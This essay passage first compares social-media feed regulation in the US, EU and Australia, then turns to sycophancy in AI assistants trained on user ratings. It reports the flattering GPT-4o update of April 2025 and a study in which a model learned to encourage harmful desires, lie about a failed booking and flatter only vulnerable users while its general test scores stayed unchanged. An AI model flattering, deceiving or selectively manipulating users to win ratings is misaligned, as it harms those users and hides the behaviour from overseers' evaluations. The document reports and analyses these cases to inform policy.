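American legislators introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, some of which treated chronological feeds as the better alternative. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between algorithmic and chronological feeds a false one. Chronological feeds reward accounts that behave like spammers, and a feed of followed accounts is impossible on a platform where users don't follow each other. The group would instead require platforms to offer several recommender systems, at least one of them optimised for long-term value to users, and to let people choose which types of item to have recommended or blocked. Minors would get the long-term version by default, or a non-personalised feed if the platform knew too little about what was valuable to them. Outside the United States, the group recommends making the long-term version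 the default for everyone.

Of the legal proposals, this one comes closest to serving what people would prefer on reflection, because it would change what the ranking optimises for. But platforms would choose how to measure long-term value, and a company that used retention could present much the same feed as before, including whatever people return to out of habit. To address this, Moehring and colleagues would require platforms to publish the data and weights in their ranking, their measures of long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge their own product teams. Outsiders could then see whether a company that claimed to optimise for long-term value still rewarded its engineers for increasing the time people spend on the platform. They could also criticise the company's measure of long-term value, but the proposal doesn't say what a good measure would be.

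The European Union requires less. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms must let users switch off profiling, meaning the use of data about a person to choose what they see. The rollout went badly at first, and regulators complained that platforms hadn't made opting out simple enough, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*. The rule protects people who don't want a company to study them, but it does much less for people who want better recommendations, since a feed without profiling could still favour the posts that engage everybody else. People who want better recommendations may even need more personalisation, because only information about the individual can distinguish a video that Ana is glad to have seen from an argument that Dan will regret.

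Australia's draft rules would require platforms to notify every new and existing user over 16 and offer them a choice of default feed, according to the Prime Minister's press release *My feed, My Way* (8 September 2026). Users could choose a feed with personalised recommendations or one that shows only the friends and creators they follow. PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026) reports that Anika Wells, the communications minister, said people could change their minds "over and over" and that many would choose the algorithm.

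Parliament passed the law on 25 November. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports a maximum penalty of 5% of a company's global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher. The law takes effect 12 months after passage, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*, so Australians may not see the notification until late 2027.

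An explicit question removes passive choice, one of the warning signs that Beshears and colleagues list, at least for people who answer it. Those who dismiss the notification get whichever feed is the default. The campaign group Teach Us Consent wanted recommendations to stay off until a user asked for them. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the group considers the notification consistent with that aim but warns that personalised feeds are still the default on existing apps. As with the retirement savings plans, the default could matter more than the wording of the question.

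Many people will also be choosing between two feeds after using only one. A second notification, after a week on each, would produce a better-informed answer. Neither option closely matches what people would prefer on reflection. A following-only feed would take away Ana's goat video unless she already followed the goat's owner, while Dan could still spend his evening arguing with football accounts he follows. The Prime Minister's release specifies whose posts would appear in that feed but not their order, and ranking them by predicted replies would put Dan's arguments at the top.

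An academic quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* points out that users can opt out of the recommended feed but not of being profiled. The academic thinks that making the safer setting the default and limiting the targets platforms may set for their ranking systems matter far more than an opt-out button. Such limits would address the targets directly, which Australia's choice of feeds does not. But a legislature or regulator would then have to decide which targets are acceptable, and users would again depend on someone else's judgement of what they want.

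## Approval ratings and time spent in AI assistants

A social media feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude writes its own replies. If Dan has an argument about a referee, a feed can show him a post saying he was right only if somebody has written one, but an assistant can tell him so in response to his own account of the argument. Ranking changes what is posted on social media gradually, as creators learn what it rewards. Training changes an assistant's replies directly, and those replies can vary with each reader.

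Users can also give an assistant's reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which looks like a better signal than a click because it expresses a judgement. But someone who rates a reply straight after reading it hasn't yet acted on the advice. Suppose an assistant tells a woman that her plan for a shop selling left-handed tools is brilliant, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. The rating records that she liked the reply when she read it, but not what she will think of it if the shop later closes.

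Ratings can shape an assistant through its training. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good replies. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, and the developers adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals with different weights, much like a feed's ranking score.

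### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this process went wrong. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person on Reddit said ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

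OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users can rate agreeable replies more highly.

Changes that each look harmless can add up. In a hypothetical case, a frank reply earns 0.20 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.08. The frank reply still leads by 0.12 after one change and by 0.04 after two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and training starts to make flattery more likely.

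OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so it was partly evaluating the model with the same signal it had just used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

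By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added checks for sycophancy to its pre-release tests and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

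This is strong evidence that test users can approve of a version that its developer soon decides is bad for them. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report the effect of removing that signal alone. OpenAI also monitored user feedback after the release, so users may have helped expose a problem that didn't show up in the test group's ratings.

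Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including any thumbs-up data is risky. OpenAI considers the ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could try to keep that benefit by training only on thumbs-down ratings. This would reduce the pressure towards flattery but not remove it, because people may also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth.

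### Training a model on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user feedback could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test situations. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies, and the researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

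| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | Encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
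| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In these runs every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for people discussing personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to treat everyone else properly.

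An invented example shows why training on approval ratings would favour flattering only the users who rate flattery highly. Suppose 98% of users approve of frank replies 70% of the time and flattering ones 30% of the time. The other 2% approve of frank replies 20% of the time and flattering ones 90% of the time. Frank replies for everyone get 69.0% approval, and flattery for everyone gets 31.2%. Being frank with the majority and flattering the 2% gets 70.4%, which would look like a modest improvement in an A/B test.

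General tests can also miss this behavior. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Using paid raters gives a developer some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. With ordinary users, it has their earlier messages, which reveal much more. These could help an assistant distinguish what Ana values from what Dan will regret, but they can also help it identify which of them is easier to flatter.

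The researchers tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

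These are early results from small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and conversations of only one or two exchanges. The ratings came from simulated users, whose weaknesses Williams and colleagues wrote into the experiment. The results therefore show that training can find and exploit a weakness, but not how many real users have it. Williams and colleagues argue that training could exploit a weakness even if very few users had it.

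### Whether people see through flattery later

A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 tested 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on personal dilemmas. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the models sided with the user 49% more often than people did. For example, if people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right.

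Participants also found the flattering replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to that assistant with similar questions, according to Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*. This is a serious problem for using return visits to correct errors in ratings, since both the ratings and the stated intention to return favoured flattery. However, the findings don't show what participants would have thought a month later, and some participants may have been right about their dilemmas.

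Delayed ratings should help when the user will find out what happened. A traveller who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that didn't exist will change her mind when she discovers this at the airport. But if an assistant persuades Dan that his friends were unfair to him and he stops calling them, he may still be grateful for the advice a year later. The advice has helped produce his approval, as the intervention did in Sunstein's example of Mary and her health plan. A later rating is still better than an immediate one, but an independent opinion of the advice would also be useful.

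Anthropic has tried to measure flattery without relying on users' approval. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports using an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On both subjects, users may never get clear proof that the advice was bad. The figures depend on the company's own classifier and don't measure what users later thought of Claude's replies.

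Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two-thirds. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, provides some outside support for an improvement. It found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did less to encourage delusions or dependence.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. OpenAI published no figures on flattery, according to Infobae, but in its own tests the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six measures. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. These results show that a reply can be less flattering without being more useful, but not that reducing flattery causes errors, since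 the update also shortened the replies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already opposed sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* (2025). A stated aim is therefore poor evidence of what training rewards, though it gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

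OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. This is the same argument from retention that the *Science* study gives a reason to doubt.

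OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The pop-up it published has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, OpenAI would learn more from the share of people who leave at that point than from which button people click.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits its models to the user's benefit rather than to revenue or to time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI comes closer to reflective preference and warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It wants the model to consider how a user might respond if she had relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. She might regret sending an angry email, for example. But the model shouldn't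 treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

If Dan asked for help with a twelfth reply about the referee, an assistant that followed this guidance might ask whether he would be glad in the morning that he had sent it, then help if he still wanted to send it. A feed has no comparable way to ask him before showing him a post.

Under OpenAI's rules, someone who tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse can later cancel the instruction by saying so. Mowshowitz would let people who want to restrain themselves make such instructions much harder to cancel. The demand for limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests that some people would welcome this.

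Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, applies a similar standard to dependence. Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her programming may need a different kind of help. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

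The two companies now have very similar aims, and both warn against paternalism. Anthropic refers to reflection more directly, but it also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", and flattery can produce that feeling. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

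### What companies measure and what they earn

Companies have begun to test whether their models follow these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to do this. Such tests can catch a flattering reply, but they don't show how heavily training weights user ratings or which metrics a product team has to improve. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, but it didn't explain the change.

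Advertising and subscriptions give the developer of an AI assistant much the same incentives as the developer of a feed, except that long conversations also raise the assistant developer's computing costs. Flattery may increase advertising revenue by keeping people talking, and subscription revenue by keeping them subscribed. A target for weekly users also creates a temptation to flatter them, even if nobody at the company cares how long they spend using the assistant.

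On 14 October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. Arizona's attorney general alleges that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and that its design maximises the time people spend on it (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). Idaho's attorney general says that trust and dependence have raised OpenAI's revenue from subscribers and advertising partners (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*).

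No court has established these allegations, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) points out, and they contradict OpenAI's stated aims. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal documents, which may show what OpenAI's teams were trying to increase, as leaked documents did for Facebook.
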